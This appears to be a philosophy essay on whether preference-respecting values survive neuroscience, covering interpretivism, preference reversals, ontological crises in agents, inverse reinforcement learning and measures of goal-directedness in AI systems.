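On preference-satisfaction theories of welfare, a person's life goes better the more she gets of what she wants. Preference utilitarians add that we should do whatever best satisfies everyone's preferences. They mean satisfaction as *Two Ways to Satisfy (and No Way to Satisfy Utilitarians)* defines it, where the world satisfies someone's preference that *p* if and only if *p* is true, whether or not the person feels satisfied. Suppose a novelist wants her sister to burn her letters after her death. If her sister burns them, that satisfies the preference even though the novelist will never know, whereas a comforting lie on her deathbed would not satisfy it.

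Consent, by contrast, depends on beliefs and intentions at least as much as on desires. A patient may dread an operation and, in one sense, much prefer to go home, but her consent counts because she understood what the surgeon proposed and meant to allow it. Respecting a choice also need not mean giving people what they would most enjoy. A host can respect a guest's choice of tea while suspecting that she would enjoy coffee more.

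All of these values require people to have attitudes with contents, so an argument that protects the values has to cover belief and intention as well as desire.

### The argument and its premises

The argument runs as follows:

1. These values refer to what people want, believe and intend.
2. To want, believe or intend something is to fit a pattern in what one does and would do, which other people can use to predict one's behaviour.
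3. A discovery about the mechanism inside people cannot remove a pattern that still predicts what they do.
4. So these values will still refer to something, whatever neuroscientists discover.

The first premise is true of most people's values but need not be true of everyone's. A doctor who agreed with Fodor might decide that what deserves respect is a sentence in the patient's head. If there were no such sentences, his value would refer to nothing. Few people hold such values. *Mild realism, causation, and folk psychology* (1995) argues that we lack sufficient reason to think everyday psychology is committed to inner states that cause actions. Posłajko thinks people do mistake beliefs for inner causes, but the mistake would matter here only if it were their reason for respecting one another's wishes. It is hard to imagine that a surgeon who learned that desires are not inner causes would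 then feel free to operate on a patient who had refused.

Interpretivists and their opponents disagree mainly about the second premise. If Fodor is right about what a desire is, people with no matching inner states would have no desires, so the argument can't be used against him. It only shows what follows for the values of people who already think of desires as patterns.

Neuroeconomists combine economic theories of choice with measurements of brain activity, and they explain choices by the "subjective value" of each option. In *From desire to subjective value*, Hartner (2014) says he thinks the everyday concept of desire has no clear place in their work. One of his reasons is that people's choices don't fit any fixed set of utilities, the numbers economists use to represent how much someone wants each outcome.

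His main evidence is the Allais paradox. In a standard version, people first choose between a certain $1 million and a gamble with an 89 per cent chance of $1 million, a 10 per cent chance of $5 million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. They then choose between an 11 per cent chance of $1 million and a 10 per cent chance of $5 million. Many people take the certain million first and the chance of five million second. Let the utility of nothing be 0, of one million *a* and of five million *b*:

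- The first choice requires *a* > 0.89*a* + 0.10*b*, so 0.11*a* > 0.10*b*.
- The second choice requires 0.10*b* > 0.11*a*.

No single set of utilities meets both conditions, so anyone who measures welfare by adding up utilities has none to add for these people. But they still want money, and a guaranteed million appeals to them more than the expected-utility formula allows. We can respect each of their choices. Researchers also discovered the paradox just by asking people to choose, without examining their brains.

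Hartner asks whether desires figure in scientific explanations of choice. He leaves open whether they exist, and says he is not arguing for eliminativism. A value can refer to things that neuroeconomists don't need to mention, just as a will can refer to nieces and godchildren.

The third premise is nearly true by definition, since a pattern that still predicts has not disappeared. But the conclusion covers every possible discovery, including that the pattern never predicted as much as we thought, or that it belonged to someone else.

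### What neuroscientists might find

Suppose an elderly woman has told her family for years that she doesn't want a ventilator to keep her alive. Neuroscientists then find that her brain stores this wish in an unfamiliar code that contains nothing like a sentence. She would still tell a new doctor the same thing, sign a form refusing the ventilator, and try to stop a nurse who ignored her wish. The findings concern how her brain implements the wish, and they don't change her family's duty to respect it.

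It would be different if her family learned that her answer depended entirely on how the question was worded and had no connection with anything else she did or felt. They would then have her words but hardly any wish to respect. Even that would cast doubt only on this wish, not on whether people want things.

Sometimes the pattern comes from the interpreter. In facilitated communication, a person who cannot speak types while a helper supports their hand. In 1993 Douglas Wheeler and colleagues tested the method by showing pictures to both people. When the pictures differed, the typists never named the one that only they had seen, and sometimes named the one the helper had seen. The helpers were apparently writing the messages without realising it. Families who acted on wishes typed this way were therefore respecting the helper's wishes. The typists had desires too, but their families had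 to look for them in other behaviour, such as what they reached for and what upset them.

Millhouse (2021) argues that a system has a pattern only if a short program can interpret it as having that pattern. This requirement could expose subtler cases of misattributed desires. If a carer needs a new rule for every twitch of a patient's hand, the wishes she reads into the twitches come from her rules. If a puppeteer or a lookup table controlled the body, the desires would also belong to someone else, either the puppeteer or whoever wrote the table.

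If doctors implant an electrode and a gambler stops wanting to gamble, they have changed what he wants, even if they can seem to have shown that he never wanted to gamble. The fact that desires can be changed in this way exposes a weakness in preference-satisfaction theories. If all that matters is a match between what people want and how the world is, a government could achieve it by drugging badly housed people until they wanted damp rooms. Someone who values consent can object that the people never agreed to the drug. Churchland's implants might even change people so thoroughly that talk of wanting no longer described them. Our values about respecting wishes would then not apply to people in future, though they would still have applied to us before the change.

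The argument therefore needs a narrower conclusion. Preference-respecting values still have something to refer to after a discovery if it doesn't show that we were wrong about what people would do in a wide range of situations, or that the patterns in their behaviour come from someone or something else. Daily life gives us so much evidence about what people would do that neuroscientists are very unlikely to show that we are wrong about people in general, though they may well show that we are wrong about a particular patient or a particular wish.

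### Desires as whatever fills the role

We can protect these values without saying that desires are patterns. Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit argued in 1990 that having beliefs and desires requires only that something in us does the job that common sense assigns to them. Similarly, a club has a treasurer if somebody keeps its accounts, whoever that is. If some brain state is usually caused by lack of water and usually makes a woman look for a drink, that state is her desire to drink, however the brain encodes it.

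This makes desires inner causes, as many people want them to be, and it could be true even if nothing in the brain resembles a sentence. But it depends more on neuroscience than the pattern view does, because there may be no single thing in the brain that plays the whole role of a desire. Berridge and Robinson's evidence that "wanting" and "liking" can occur separately suggests that two systems share some of that role. If they do, it is unclear whether the brain contains anything that counts as a desire in this sense.

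Hartner objects that subjective value is a poor candidate for the role of desire, because even the options a person rejects have some. This doesn't seem to be a problem, since a woman who orders the cake can want the ice cream too, and we explain her order by saying that she wanted the cake more. His stronger objection is that philosophers defined the role before looking at the science, and neuroeconomists need not find anything that fills it.

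### Carrying a value into a new theory

We could also accept that our old picture of desire was wrong and deliberately revise the value to fit the new one. Programmers face a precise version of this problem, as de Blanc explained in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011). Suppose an agent's goal is to keep a region at a certain temperature, and its model of the world, or ontology, defines temperature by the movement of atoms. If the agent adopts a quantum model with no clearly defined atoms, its goal may no longer be defined. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis.

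His solution is to translate each state of the new model into the old one, and to value it as much as the old state it translates into. A good translation lets each model simulate the other. If we translate a new state into the old model, predict the effect of an action there, and translate the result back, we should get roughly what the new model predicts. The two models should also predict roughly the same observations.

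De Blanc tested this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four cells and wants to stand at the right-hand end. The agent then learns that the corridor has five cells. The best translation found in ten runs of a search program matched the ends with the ends, the new second cell with the old second, and the new fourth with the old third. It matched the new middle cell with the old second and third cells, with a probability of about a half each. The agent should therefore still go to the right-hand end. If it had wanted to stand in the second cell instead, the same translation would give the new middle cell about half the value of the new second cell.

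For desires, the old model is everyday psychology and the new one is neuroscience. Countless brain states would translate into "wants tea", and a value that concerns wanting tea would carry over to all of them. The translation works only if the old model predicts people well, since otherwise it could not match the new one. Interpretivists call desires real because everyday psychology predicts people well, and the same success would let us carry our values over to a neuroscientific theory if we had to. But de Blanc calls his translation method ad hoc. It covers only models with finitely many states and would take far too much computation for large ones.

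He adds that humans face ontological crises too, and suggests studying how they resolve them. According to Wei Dai's *Ontological crisis in humans*, we mostly keep the old picture of the world and consult the new physics in a few special situations, rather than translating our values. A nurse does the same when she asks a patient what he wants and thinks about his brain chemistry only if he is delirious.

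In the Arbital article *Rescuing the utility function*, Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that when we learn that something we value is made of something unexpected, we should by default go on valuing it. He imagines people who care about warmth and then learn that heat is the disordered motion of particles. They could despair because there is "really" no heat, or they could conclude that the warm water was warm all along. He thinks the despair depends on the value judgement that only fundamental things can matter, which the physics doesn't support. He lists wanting among the concepts that need this treatment, because experiments have shown that people's preferences can be circular and inconsistent.

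Heat is an easy case. Bayesian Investor complains in *Ontological Crises* (2018) that writers usually pick examples in which it is fairly obvious what people would want to do. Yudkowsky does consider harder cases, such as people who had valued the "heat" of chilli peppers and of fires as one thing and would have to decide whether to go on valuing both. The split between "wanting" and "liking" requires a similar decision about desire. For example, hospital staff who want to respect an addict's wishes have to decide how much weight to give a craving for something he no longer enjoys.

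Churchland's forecast is harder still, because he expects neuroscientists to replace the concept of desire, not to tell us what desires are made of. When a value is built on a false theory, Yudkowsky suggests going back to what people cared about before they adopted the theory. Someone who valued warmth as "caloric", a fluid that scientists once thought carried heat, should go back to valuing warmth rather than switch to the most similar fluid. Similarly, if there were no desires, we could still care about the woman who pushes the ventilator away, and look for new words for what we care about.

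Nothing forces us to follow Yudkowsky's rule. He admits that someone who stopped caring about warmth would be just as consistent as someone who kept caring, and that his case for the rule appeals to the intuitions of people who haven't yet decided. If desires are patterns, we don't need the rule to keep respecting them, since we would have been right about what they are. The rule is more useful as a fallback for people who doubt the pattern view.

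### Why nobody wrongs a thermostat

On Dennett's view, even a thermostat fits a simple pattern of wanting, but nobody wrongs it by turning it down. If we exclude the thermostat because its behaviour is too simple, the same problem arises with a chess computer, which plays as though it wanted to win but isn't wronged when we beat it. Someone can therefore object that respecting patterns of wanting protects the wrong thing. If some of these patterns earn no respect, something else must explain why a person's do, and neuroscientists might discover that people lack it.

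Complexity is one candidate for what makes a desire worth respecting. It comes in degrees and shows in what someone does, so neuroscientists could hardly discover that people lack it. But it is a poor reason for respect, because playing better does not give a chess computer a stronger claim to win.

The capacity to feel is a better candidate for what makes a desire matter. If only the desires of creatures that can feel matter, then discoveries about the brain matter too, since they might show that an animal we ignore can suffer, or that a patient who seems unconscious is not. Ordinary discoveries are unlikely to show that healthy adults feel nothing, but the argument about patterns does not rule out that possibility, because the argument is about what people want, not what they feel. Anyone who takes this view must also explain why executors should carry out the wishes of the dead, presumably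 by pointing out that the dead could once feel.

A third candidate is endorsement. A person endorses a desire when she is willing to stand by it. *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* uses "desires" for everything that leads someone to do one thing rather than another, including being unable to resist another cigarette. That definition is sensible for explaining behaviour, but a friend can respect a smoker's wishes by refusing her a cigarette if she asked him to yesterday and will thank him tomorrow. Endorsement also excludes thermostats, which have no attitude towards their settings. Endorsement is itself a pattern in what someone says, regrets and arranges for herself, so the argument covers it. But respect can't always require endorsement, because we should still feed a hungry baby, who neither endorses nor rejects wanting milk.

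These values probably don't all require the same thing beyond desires. Consent requires understanding, so a surgeon can't get it from a baby. Concern for welfare applies only to a creature whose life can go well or badly for it. The argument about patterns shows that these values have desires to refer to, but it doesn't give anyone a reason to care about those desires.

### Oesterheld's formula

The blogger niplav (2023), who is unconvinced by preference utilitarianism, asks where in the world preferences are located and which physical structures have them. Oesterheld (2015), in *Formalizing Preference Utilitarianism in Physical World Models*, had already proposed an answer for worlds like the Game of Life. Any finite group of cells, together with their states, counts as a structure, and we have to work out which preferences, if any, it has, because the description of the world doesn't identify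 the agents.

He describes his method as reversing the intentional stance, because it starts from a structure and infers its goals. He asks how likely it is that someone who chose this structure was trying to achieve a goal *u*. With *s* for the structure, Bayes' theorem gives

P(*u* | *s*) = P(*s* | *u*) × P(*u*) / P(*s*)

P(*s* | *u*) is the probability that a roughly rational agent with that goal would choose the structure. P(*u*) is the goal's probability before we look at the structure, and Oesterheld suggests making it higher for goals with shorter descriptions. Dividing by P(*s*) makes the probabilities of all the goals add up to 1.

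Suppose someone puts a thermostat in a room but could have used any of 1,000 devices. Ten of them, including this one, would keep the room at 20 degrees. All 1,000 would increase entropy, or disorder, about equally. The prior probabilities below are invented for illustration.

| Possible goal | Prior probability | Chance of choosing this device | Product | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the room at 20 degrees | 0.1 | 1/10 | 0.01 | 92% |
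| Increase entropy | 0.9 | 1/1,000 | 0.0009 | 8% |
| Have exactly this device in exactly this spot | 0.000001 | 1 | 0.000001 | 0.01% |

Increasing entropy rates poorly as the thermostat's goal because any device would have done it. The tailor-made goal fits the thermostat perfectly but is so specific that its prior probability is almost zero. The idea that a lectern wants to stay where it is would also rate poorly under the formula, since almost any heavy object would stay there equally well.

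To find a structure's welfare, Oesterheld multiplies the probability of each possible goal by how well the world's whole history fulfils it, and adds the results. Total welfare is the sum over every structure that ever exists. He says that a structure has no "true intentions" behind these probabilities, because the structure is all there is. This resembles Dennett's view that there is no further fact about what someone wants beyond the patterns that fit her. How a brain encodes anything also makes no difference to the formula, as long as the result serves the goal equally well, so findings about coding alone would not change the preferences it assigns.

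However, the formula attributes preferences to far too many things. Oesterheld treats a structure's goal as the goal of someone who might have chosen it, which does not distinguish wanting something from being useful for it. Anyone who wanted grated cheese would choose a cheese grater over nearly everything else of its size, so the formula assigns the grater a strong preference for grated cheese. It would likewise assign a lookup table that talks sensibly the goals of the people who wrote it.

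Counting every structure makes this worse. A patch of only 100 cells contains 2¹⁰⁰ groups of cells, more than 10³⁰, and each one counts again at every tick. Oesterheld expects meaningless groups to "want" only things that make no difference, but he admits that trivial agents with trivial preferences might dominate the total. Nobody can check, because no computer could calculate the formula even in principle. The formula also leaves open how to compare one structure's preferences with another's. Doubling all of a structure's utilities describes the same preferences but gives them twice the weight.

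He could avoid these results by counting only structures that are alive, conscious or capable of moral judgement. He declines because such properties seem very hard to define for groups of cells, at least in yes-or-no terms. But a property that is hard to define may still be the one that matters. People knew they owed something to a hungry child and nothing to a cheese grater without being able to define either in terms of its particles.

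## When different readings of a person disagree about what she wants

Some questions about what a particular person wants may have no answer, even if neuroscientists never discover that people have no desires. If two interpretations fit her equally well but conflict, someone trying to respect her wishes may not know which one to act on.

### The student who keeps enrolling

A student has enrolled at a university every autumn for four years and attends about one lecture in ten. She spends most days with friends or in bed, and tells her parents that the course is going well. She once cried over a failed exam that they never heard about.

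Her tutor thinks she wants the degree but is weak-willed. Her sister thinks she wants leisure and enrols to please their parents. The tutor regards the missed lectures as lapses, and the sister blames the tears on a bad night's sleep. Both expect her to enrol again and miss most of the lectures, but the tutor would find her a study group and phone her every morning, while the sister would help her tell their parents she is leaving.

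The obvious test is to change her circumstances. If her parents said they didn't mind whether she got a degree, the sister would expect her to leave and the tutor would expect her to stay. Anyone who cares about her should try such tests first. But she might stay if she heard the news after a good seminar and leave if she heard it on a wet Monday. In that case, what she would do supports neither reading. She would resemble Ella, except that the tutor and the sister disagree more about how to help her than about what she will do next.

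The tutor could keep his view even if the result were clear. If she left, he could say that she had wanted the degree all along but lacked the willpower to continue without her parents' interest.

### Any goal fits any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that a move like the tutor's is always available. They were studying inverse reinforcement learning, in which a computer program observes what someone does and infers her goals. They describe a person with three things:

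- A **reward function**, *R*, gives each action in each situation a number for how well it serves her goals.
- A **policy**, *π*, lists what she does in every situation.
- A **planner**, *p*, turns any reward function into a policy, and contains all her rationality, biases and weaknesses.

A planner *p* and a reward function *R* fit her if *p*(*R*) = *π*, where *π* is her actual policy. By the theorem, for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. The proof uses a planner that returns her actual policy whatever reward function we give it. So any goal is compatible with everything she does. Watching her for longer would not help, because the proof already assumes that we know what she would do in every situation.

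Suppose the student faces only two decisions, and that she enrols and then stays in bed. Three very different descriptions produce exactly this behaviour:

| Description | Reward for enrolling / not enrolling | Reward for staying in bed / going to the lecture | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational, with goal *R* | 1 / 0 | 1 / 0 | Take the action with the highest reward |
| Anti-rational, with the opposite goal | −1 / 0 | −1 / 0 | Take the action with the lowest reward |
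| No goal, fixed habit | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | Enrol and stay in bed, whatever the rewards |

We might hope to reject the last two because they are needlessly complicated. Armstrong and Mindermann show that they are not. They measure the complexity of a description by the length of the shortest program that produces it, the same idea that Dennett borrowed from Chaitin. Their argument runs as follows:

1. From any pair that fits her, one short instruction gives her policy, namely "apply the planner to the reward function". So no such pair can be much simpler than the policy itself.
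2. Another short instruction turns her policy into any of the three pairs in the table. So these pairs are at most slightly more complex than the policy.
3. The three pairs are therefore among the simplest that fit her.
4. Reversing both the planner and the reward function also takes only a short instruction. So whatever her true goals are, the opposite goals, pursued by someone who gets everything backwards, are about equally simple.

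The length of a program depends on the programming language, and someone could design a language in which the true description of the student is a single character. The argument therefore applies only to languages that can express these few operations briefly, which seems a fair restriction. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, without proving it, that any sensible account of a real person is more complex than the absurd ones, because it would have to specify the size of each of her biases, such as how much an irrelevant number affects what she will pay for chocolate or wine.

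This result limits what the real-pattern criterion can do. The shortest description of the student may save many bits, but we can't use its length to decide which part to call her goal and which to call her way of pursuing it. Oesterheld's formula, which also favours simple goals, avoids the problem only by assuming that the agent is roughly rational.

### A norm inside the description

Interpretivists make the same assumption, which excludes the last two descriptions. Someone who reliably does what she most hates is not rational, and neither the tutor nor the sister considers that the student may hate both universities and beds. Someone with no goals is not an agent whose actions we can explain by what she wants.

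Assuming that she is rational does not rule out the first description, on which she wants precisely to enrol and then stay in bed. Dennett would replace this tailor-made goal with more familiar ones, such as comfort and other people's approval, because he attributes to people the desires they ought to have, which is a second norm in addition to rationality. We also can't use rationality alone to choose between the tutor's reading and the sister's, because if we always chose the reading that made someone more rational, we would never find anyone weak-willed. In discussing economists who infer preferences from choices, Armstrong and Mindermann similarly argue that failing to reach an achievable goal doesn't show that someone wanted to fail.

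So a description of what the student wants contains judgements about what it makes sense to want and do. Armstrong and Mindermann call these "normative assumptions" and compare their result to David Hume's claim that we cannot derive what ought to be from what is. People often agree about when someone is being irrational, so Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share such assumptions and did not learn them by observation.

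This may look like a serious defect, because a duty to respect what people want is supposed to restrain those who think they know what is good for others. It restrains them less if their own ideas about what is worth wanting help determine what another person wants. For example, a tutor who has devoted his career to universities will easily believe that his student longs for a degree.

But the norm that excludes anti-rational people does no such harm. A surveyor has to assume that her tape doesn't stretch every time she moves it, and no measurement could prove this without a similar assumption about something else, yet the size of the field is still a matter of fact. Similarly, nobody could attribute desires to anyone without assuming that people mostly pursue what they want, and given that assumption, it is a fact that the student does not hate her bed. Examining her brain wouldn't let us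 drop the assumption, because neuroscientists can recognise a signal as wanting only by looking at what people pursue.

Norms about which goals are worth having are riskier, because people disagree about them. In a close case, these norms can determine the answer, and the tutor may then present a recommendation as a discovery about what she wants. He can reduce the risk by stating his assumptions.

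### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

Real people's choices can also support conflicting readings of what they want. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, asked 173 male students to choose between pairs of imaginary bets with nearly equal average payoffs. In one pair, the safer bet offered a 99 per cent chance of winning $4 and a 1 per cent chance of losing $1. The riskier bet offered a 33 per cent chance of winning $16 and a 67 per cent chance of losing $2. About an hour later, the students named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet.

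If people have one ranking of the bets, they should ask more for the bet they chose. The students chose the safer bet about half the time but put the higher price on it only 12 per cent of the time. Every time they chose the safer bet, 127 of them (73 per cent) put a higher price on the riskier one. The opposite reversal was rare, and 83 per cent of the students never made it, so carelessness cannot explain the results.

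Lichtenstein and Slovic think that people setting a price start from the amount they could win and don't reduce it enough for the poor odds. People choosing between two bets have no such starting point, and they give the odds more weight. When participants named the most they would pay for a bet, instead of the price they would sell it for, they made fewer of the predicted reversals, though still more than of the opposite kind.

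In a third experiment, 14 students played the bets for real money after careful instruction and repeated chances to reconsider. Six always made the predicted reversal and five sometimes did. Lichtenstein and Slovic later found reversals among casino patrons in Las Vegas too (*Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*).

The experimenters then tried to talk 11 of the 14 students out of their answers. Six changed some answers after a little persuasion, and three did so only after learning how someone could exploit them. In an interview that Lichtenstein and Slovic transcribed, a student had priced a risky bet at 550 points and a safe one at 400, but had chosen the safe one every time. An experimenter could sell him the risky bet for 550, swap it for the safe one he preferred, and buy the safe one back for 400. He would lose 150 points each time, without playing a bet. The other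 two students understood how they could be exploited and still refused to change anything, insisting that their answers reflected how they felt.

We can predict both the students' choices and their prices, and they all want to win money. But choosing and pricing are the two ordinary ways to find out which bet a student wants more, and here they give opposite answers. Neither is better evidence of his real preference.

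### Purified preferences

Such findings are awkward for economists who measure welfare by preference satisfaction. In another experiment, Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler gave some students a coffee mug and asked what they would sell it for. The median answer was $7.12. Other students, who could choose between a mug and money, valued the mug at $3.12. Both groups would go home with either a mug or some money, so the difference seems irrational, but it doesn't show which price is mistaken.

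Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, criticise a common response to such cases. Economists who "purify" preferences treat inconsistent choices as errors and try to work out what a person would have chosen with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control. Bleichrodt, Pinto-Prades and Wakker, for instance, propose that a doctor choosing a treatment for an unconscious patient take the patient's earlier survey answers and correct them for an exaggerated fear of losses and a distorted sense of probability.

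Infante and colleagues object that this view treats a person as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell. They imagine Joe, who picks cream cake or fruit, whichever is at the front of a cafeteria counter, and SuperReasoner, who has Joe's tastes but also Einstein's intelligence, a supercomputer's memory and Gandhi's self-control. SuperReasoner knows exactly how healthy the fruit is and how pleasant the cake would be, but these facts may not determine which is better overall. If they don't, he makes no error of reasoning by taking whichever is at the front, and correcting Joe's mistakes would not reveal a fixed preference.

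They accept that some choices are plain mistakes, as when a household pays more than it needs to for the same electricity. But in the student's case, nobody can remove the mistakes without first deciding what she wants. The tutor thinks that with complete self-control the student would get up for lectures, while the sister thinks she would stop giving in to her parents.

*The Econ within or the Econ above* defends purification without the implausible psychology of an inner agent. It appeals instead to structural rationality, which is roughly whether someone's attitudes fit together. But the student's attitudes would fit together if she gave up either her idle mornings or the degree, so we can't tell from coherence alone which to purify away.

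### Guala on preferences as dispositions

In *Preferences*, Guala holds that nothing has to lie behind a person's choices in this way, because preferences are dispositions to choose that depend on what the person believes. Tony prefers Pizza Vesuvio but thinks it is closed, so he eats at Bella Napoli. Vincent eats there because he likes it better. The two men make the same choice but have different preferences, so a preference is not simply a choice. We can tell them apart by letting Tony know that Vesuvio is open.

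Guala also denies that preferences must be mental states, a view that Dietrich and List (2016), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, defend. Different mechanisms can produce the same preference, and some of them are not psychological. Suppose three members of a hiring committee rank the candidates differently, and the rules require a majority vote on each pair:

- The first ranks Smith above Jones and Jones above Brown.
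- The second ranks Brown above Smith and Smith above Jones.
- The third ranks Jones above Brown and Brown above Smith.

Smith beats Jones, Jones beats Brown, and Brown beats Smith, each by two votes to one. The committee's preferences are circular although no member's are, and there is no reason to think it has a true ranking hidden behind the votes. Guala's account lets us say the same of a person whose choices conflict. It also explains why the causes of the conflict still matter to anyone who wants to help, since a committee needs different rules, while a person may need someone to present the options differently. If the student misses lectures because she is depressed, a study group may be useless even if the tutor is right about the degree.

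### Measuring welfare as finding a pattern

Ross, who edited the 2026 book on real patterns with Millhouse and Petersen, has long argued that the intentional stance is the best defence of how mainstream microeconomists work. He returns to the argument in *The intentional stance and revealed preference* (2025). In *Behavioral Welfare Economics and the Quantitative Intentional Stance* (2023), Harrison and Ross apply the stance to welfare. They argue that because a typical person's choices are noisy and inconsistent, economists must include a principled account of mistaken choices in the models they use to estimate what people want.

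The arithmetic for the printed dots could also be used to compare two readings of a person. Suppose a woman makes 100 choices between lotteries. A simple rule about what she wants gets 20 of them wrong, and recording those exceptions takes about 72 bits with the most efficient code. A more complicated rule gets 10 wrong, and recording them takes about 47 bits. The second rule is the better description if stating it takes fewer than 25 extra bits. An economist can make this comparison without assuming that she has an inner rational agent.

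But the comparison shows only which rule best describes the woman's choices. If that rule includes a strong dislike of losses, the economist still has to decide whether the dislike is part of what the woman wants or a bias that keeps her from getting it, and the economist's advice will depend on the answer. This is again the choice between a goal and a way of pursuing it. The economist still needs a normative assumption, but a principled account of mistakes makes it explicit, so that others can challenge it.

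### What to do when the readings conflict

The tutor could act only on what both readings have in common. Infante and colleagues describe a similar rule from the economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel. A planner should respect a person's preference between two things only if it stays the same however they are presented, and should learn "to live with whatever ambiguity remains". Infante and colleagues call this rather unhelpful, since it gives no guidance when the preference changes with the presentation.

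The tutor can look for actions that make sense on both readings. A year's leave of absence would keep the student's place if she wants the degree, and free her from lectures without a family quarrel if she doesn't. But the university will not extend the leave for ever, so somebody will eventually have to decide.

That person could be the student. If she says that she wants the degree and takes responsibility for it, saying so may help make it true. An adult is also entitled to decide whether to stay at university, even if she is wrong about what she wants. Collins explains in *Robert Sugden's The Community of Advantage* that Sugden wants to replace the utilitarian basis of economics with contractarianism, which looks to what people could agree to. Economists would then have less need to reconstruct people's hidden preferences. Thoma (2020) discusses the same book and asks how welfare economists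 can avoid paternalism when choices vary with details that seem irrelevant.

Letting her decide does not remove that difficulty. She may give one answer in front of her parents and another over a drink with her sister, just as the gamblers gave one answer when choosing between bets and another when pricing them. Someone still has to choose where she is asked, or let her choose. Letting her decide also doesn't help the doctor whose patient is unconscious.

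We may also have to accept that there is no fact about whether the student wants the degree more than the leisure, as there may be none about whether the smoker who buys cartons wants to quit. We would still have a duty to respect her wishes in general, since she clearly wants other things, such as her friends' company and her parents' good opinion. Similarly, two farmers may have no exact boundary between their fields, but each still owns nearly all the land he farms. There is a risk of deciding too early that there is no fact about what she wants more, since further evidence might still favor one reading.

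Accepting the vagueness does change what the tutor can honestly claim. He can offer her the leave of absence, ask her in private what she wants to do, and phone her in the mornings if she says she wants to stay and would like the calls. He would then be holding her to a decision she had made, but he could not claim to have known all along what she really wanted.

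## Attributing goals to AI systems

The tutor and the sister disagree about what the student wants, but both assume she wants something. With a computer program, people also have to decide whether it wants anything. Dennett's chess player could try the intentional stance and keep using it if it helped. Researchers have since turned the stance into a calculation, and some now apply it to language models. These programs learn from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next, and companies also run them as "agents", which use other software to carry out multi-step tasks.

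### Agents and devices

Oesterheld's formula for preferences combined the intentional stance with Bayes' theorem, but no computer could calculate it. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) presented an early version that a computer could run, at least for a toy world. An observer records what a system does, then compares descriptions of it as a device, with a rule that fixes its response to each situation, with descriptions of it as an agent, which has a goal and tends to take the best available step towards it.

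The system is a triangle that moves one cell at a time through a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. An observer has to judge whether it is a device or an agent. If it is a device, it responds only to its last move and the kind of cell in front of it. There are 24 such situations and four possible moves in each, which allows about 280 trillion rules. If it is an agent, it is heading for one of the balloons. The observer starts by treating the two possibilities as equally likely. Suppose the device rules together give the triangle's actual route a probability of 1 in 1,000, and the four goals together give it 1 in 50. The route is then 20 times as likely if the triangle is an agent, so the observer should be about 95 per cent sure that it is one.

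Orseau and colleagues also discuss three examples from Dennett. A falling stone is easier to describe with Newton's laws than with a goal, since "it wants to reach the ground" doesn't explain why it follows a parabola. For a thermostat, the mechanical description ("start heating when the room is too cold") and the goal ("keep the room at the chosen temperature") are about equally simple. The third example is a part of the go-playing program AlphaGo that can play well without searching ahead. A mechanical description of it would be an enormous list of numbers, but its goal can be described simply as winning.

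That short description helps only someone who can work out which moves would win. Orseau and colleagues recognise this difficulty. If we count only the length of a description, we can redescribe any agent as a device by adding a fixed set of instructions for finding the best action, so they suggest counting computing time too. Their probability therefore depends on what the observer knows and can calculate. Dennett found it intolerable that being a believer might depend on how clever the observer is. But the probability concerns which description an observer should use, and the triangle's route leads to the red balloon regardless of who is watching.

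### How many bits a goal saves

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, measured how far a system pursues a particular goal. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness, is how much better we can predict the system by treating it as a noisy pursuer of that goal than by guessing at random. We can calculate it in four steps:

1. Choose a goal and give each outcome a utility. For a mouse that may want cheese, this could be 1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it.
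2. For each average utility the mouse could achieve, find the way of choosing that achieves it and is otherwise as random as possible.
3. Pick whichever of these best predicts what the mouse actually does.
4. Subtract the accuracy of someone who treats every option as equally likely.

When there is only one decision, the noisy pursuer in step 2 chooses option *d* with probability

P(*d*) = e^(*βU*(*d*)) / Σ e^(*βU*(*d′*))

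Here *U* is the utility and the sum covers all the options. The number *β* measures how consistently the mouse pursues the goal. If *β* is 0, the mouse chooses at random, and if *β* is very large, it almost always takes the best option.

Suppose the mouse can turn left or right, and turns towards the cheese 90 per cent of the time. The best-fitting *β* is about 1.1. Recording a choice between two equally likely options takes one bit, but for someone who knows about the cheese, the most efficient code averages about 0.47 bits per choice, a saving of about 0.53 bits. The arithmetic is the same for a bar-code frame with 10 per cent noise, where knowing about the bars saves 478 of the 900 bits, or about 0.53 per dot.

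| How often the mouse turns towards the cheese | Bits saved per decision |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 80% | 0.28 |
| 90% | 0.53 |
| 100% | 1 |
| 10% | 0.53 |

The last row is correct because *β* can be negative, and a mouse that nearly always avoids cheese is as predictable as one that nearly always seeks it. MacDermott and colleagues suggest adding a minus sign for anyone who finds this odd. A lectern scores zero for the goal of staying where it is, because it has no options, and a mouse scores zero for any goal it cannot affect.

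A program also gets a low score for a goal that is easy to reach. In one experiment, MacDermott and colleagues had a program walk across a grid to a target beside a cliff, always by the best route. As they enlarged the target, the program's score for having it as a goal fell, because more ways of walking would have reached it. But when they searched for the goal that best fitted the program's behavior, the score stayed high, because the program always went to the nearest part of the target, as if that part were its only goal.

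If goals can mention the system's own actions, anything that behaves consistently gets a perfect score for wanting to do exactly what it does. MacDermott and colleagues therefore say that measuring a language model's goals with respect to the text it writes would not be very insightful. We have to choose some effect of the text instead, such as whether a customer buys something, and the score may be misleadingly low if nobody thinks of the right effect. Watching the system is also not enough, because we must be able to try out other behaviour in the same surroundings.

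In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue that no measure of goal-directedness can be objective. A mouse heading for cheese may want that piece, any cheese or an end to its hunger, and all three goals predict the same turns. With two mice, one may walk away from the cheese as a bluff, and calculating the score soon becomes infeasible. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a score shows only how well a formal model fits a system.

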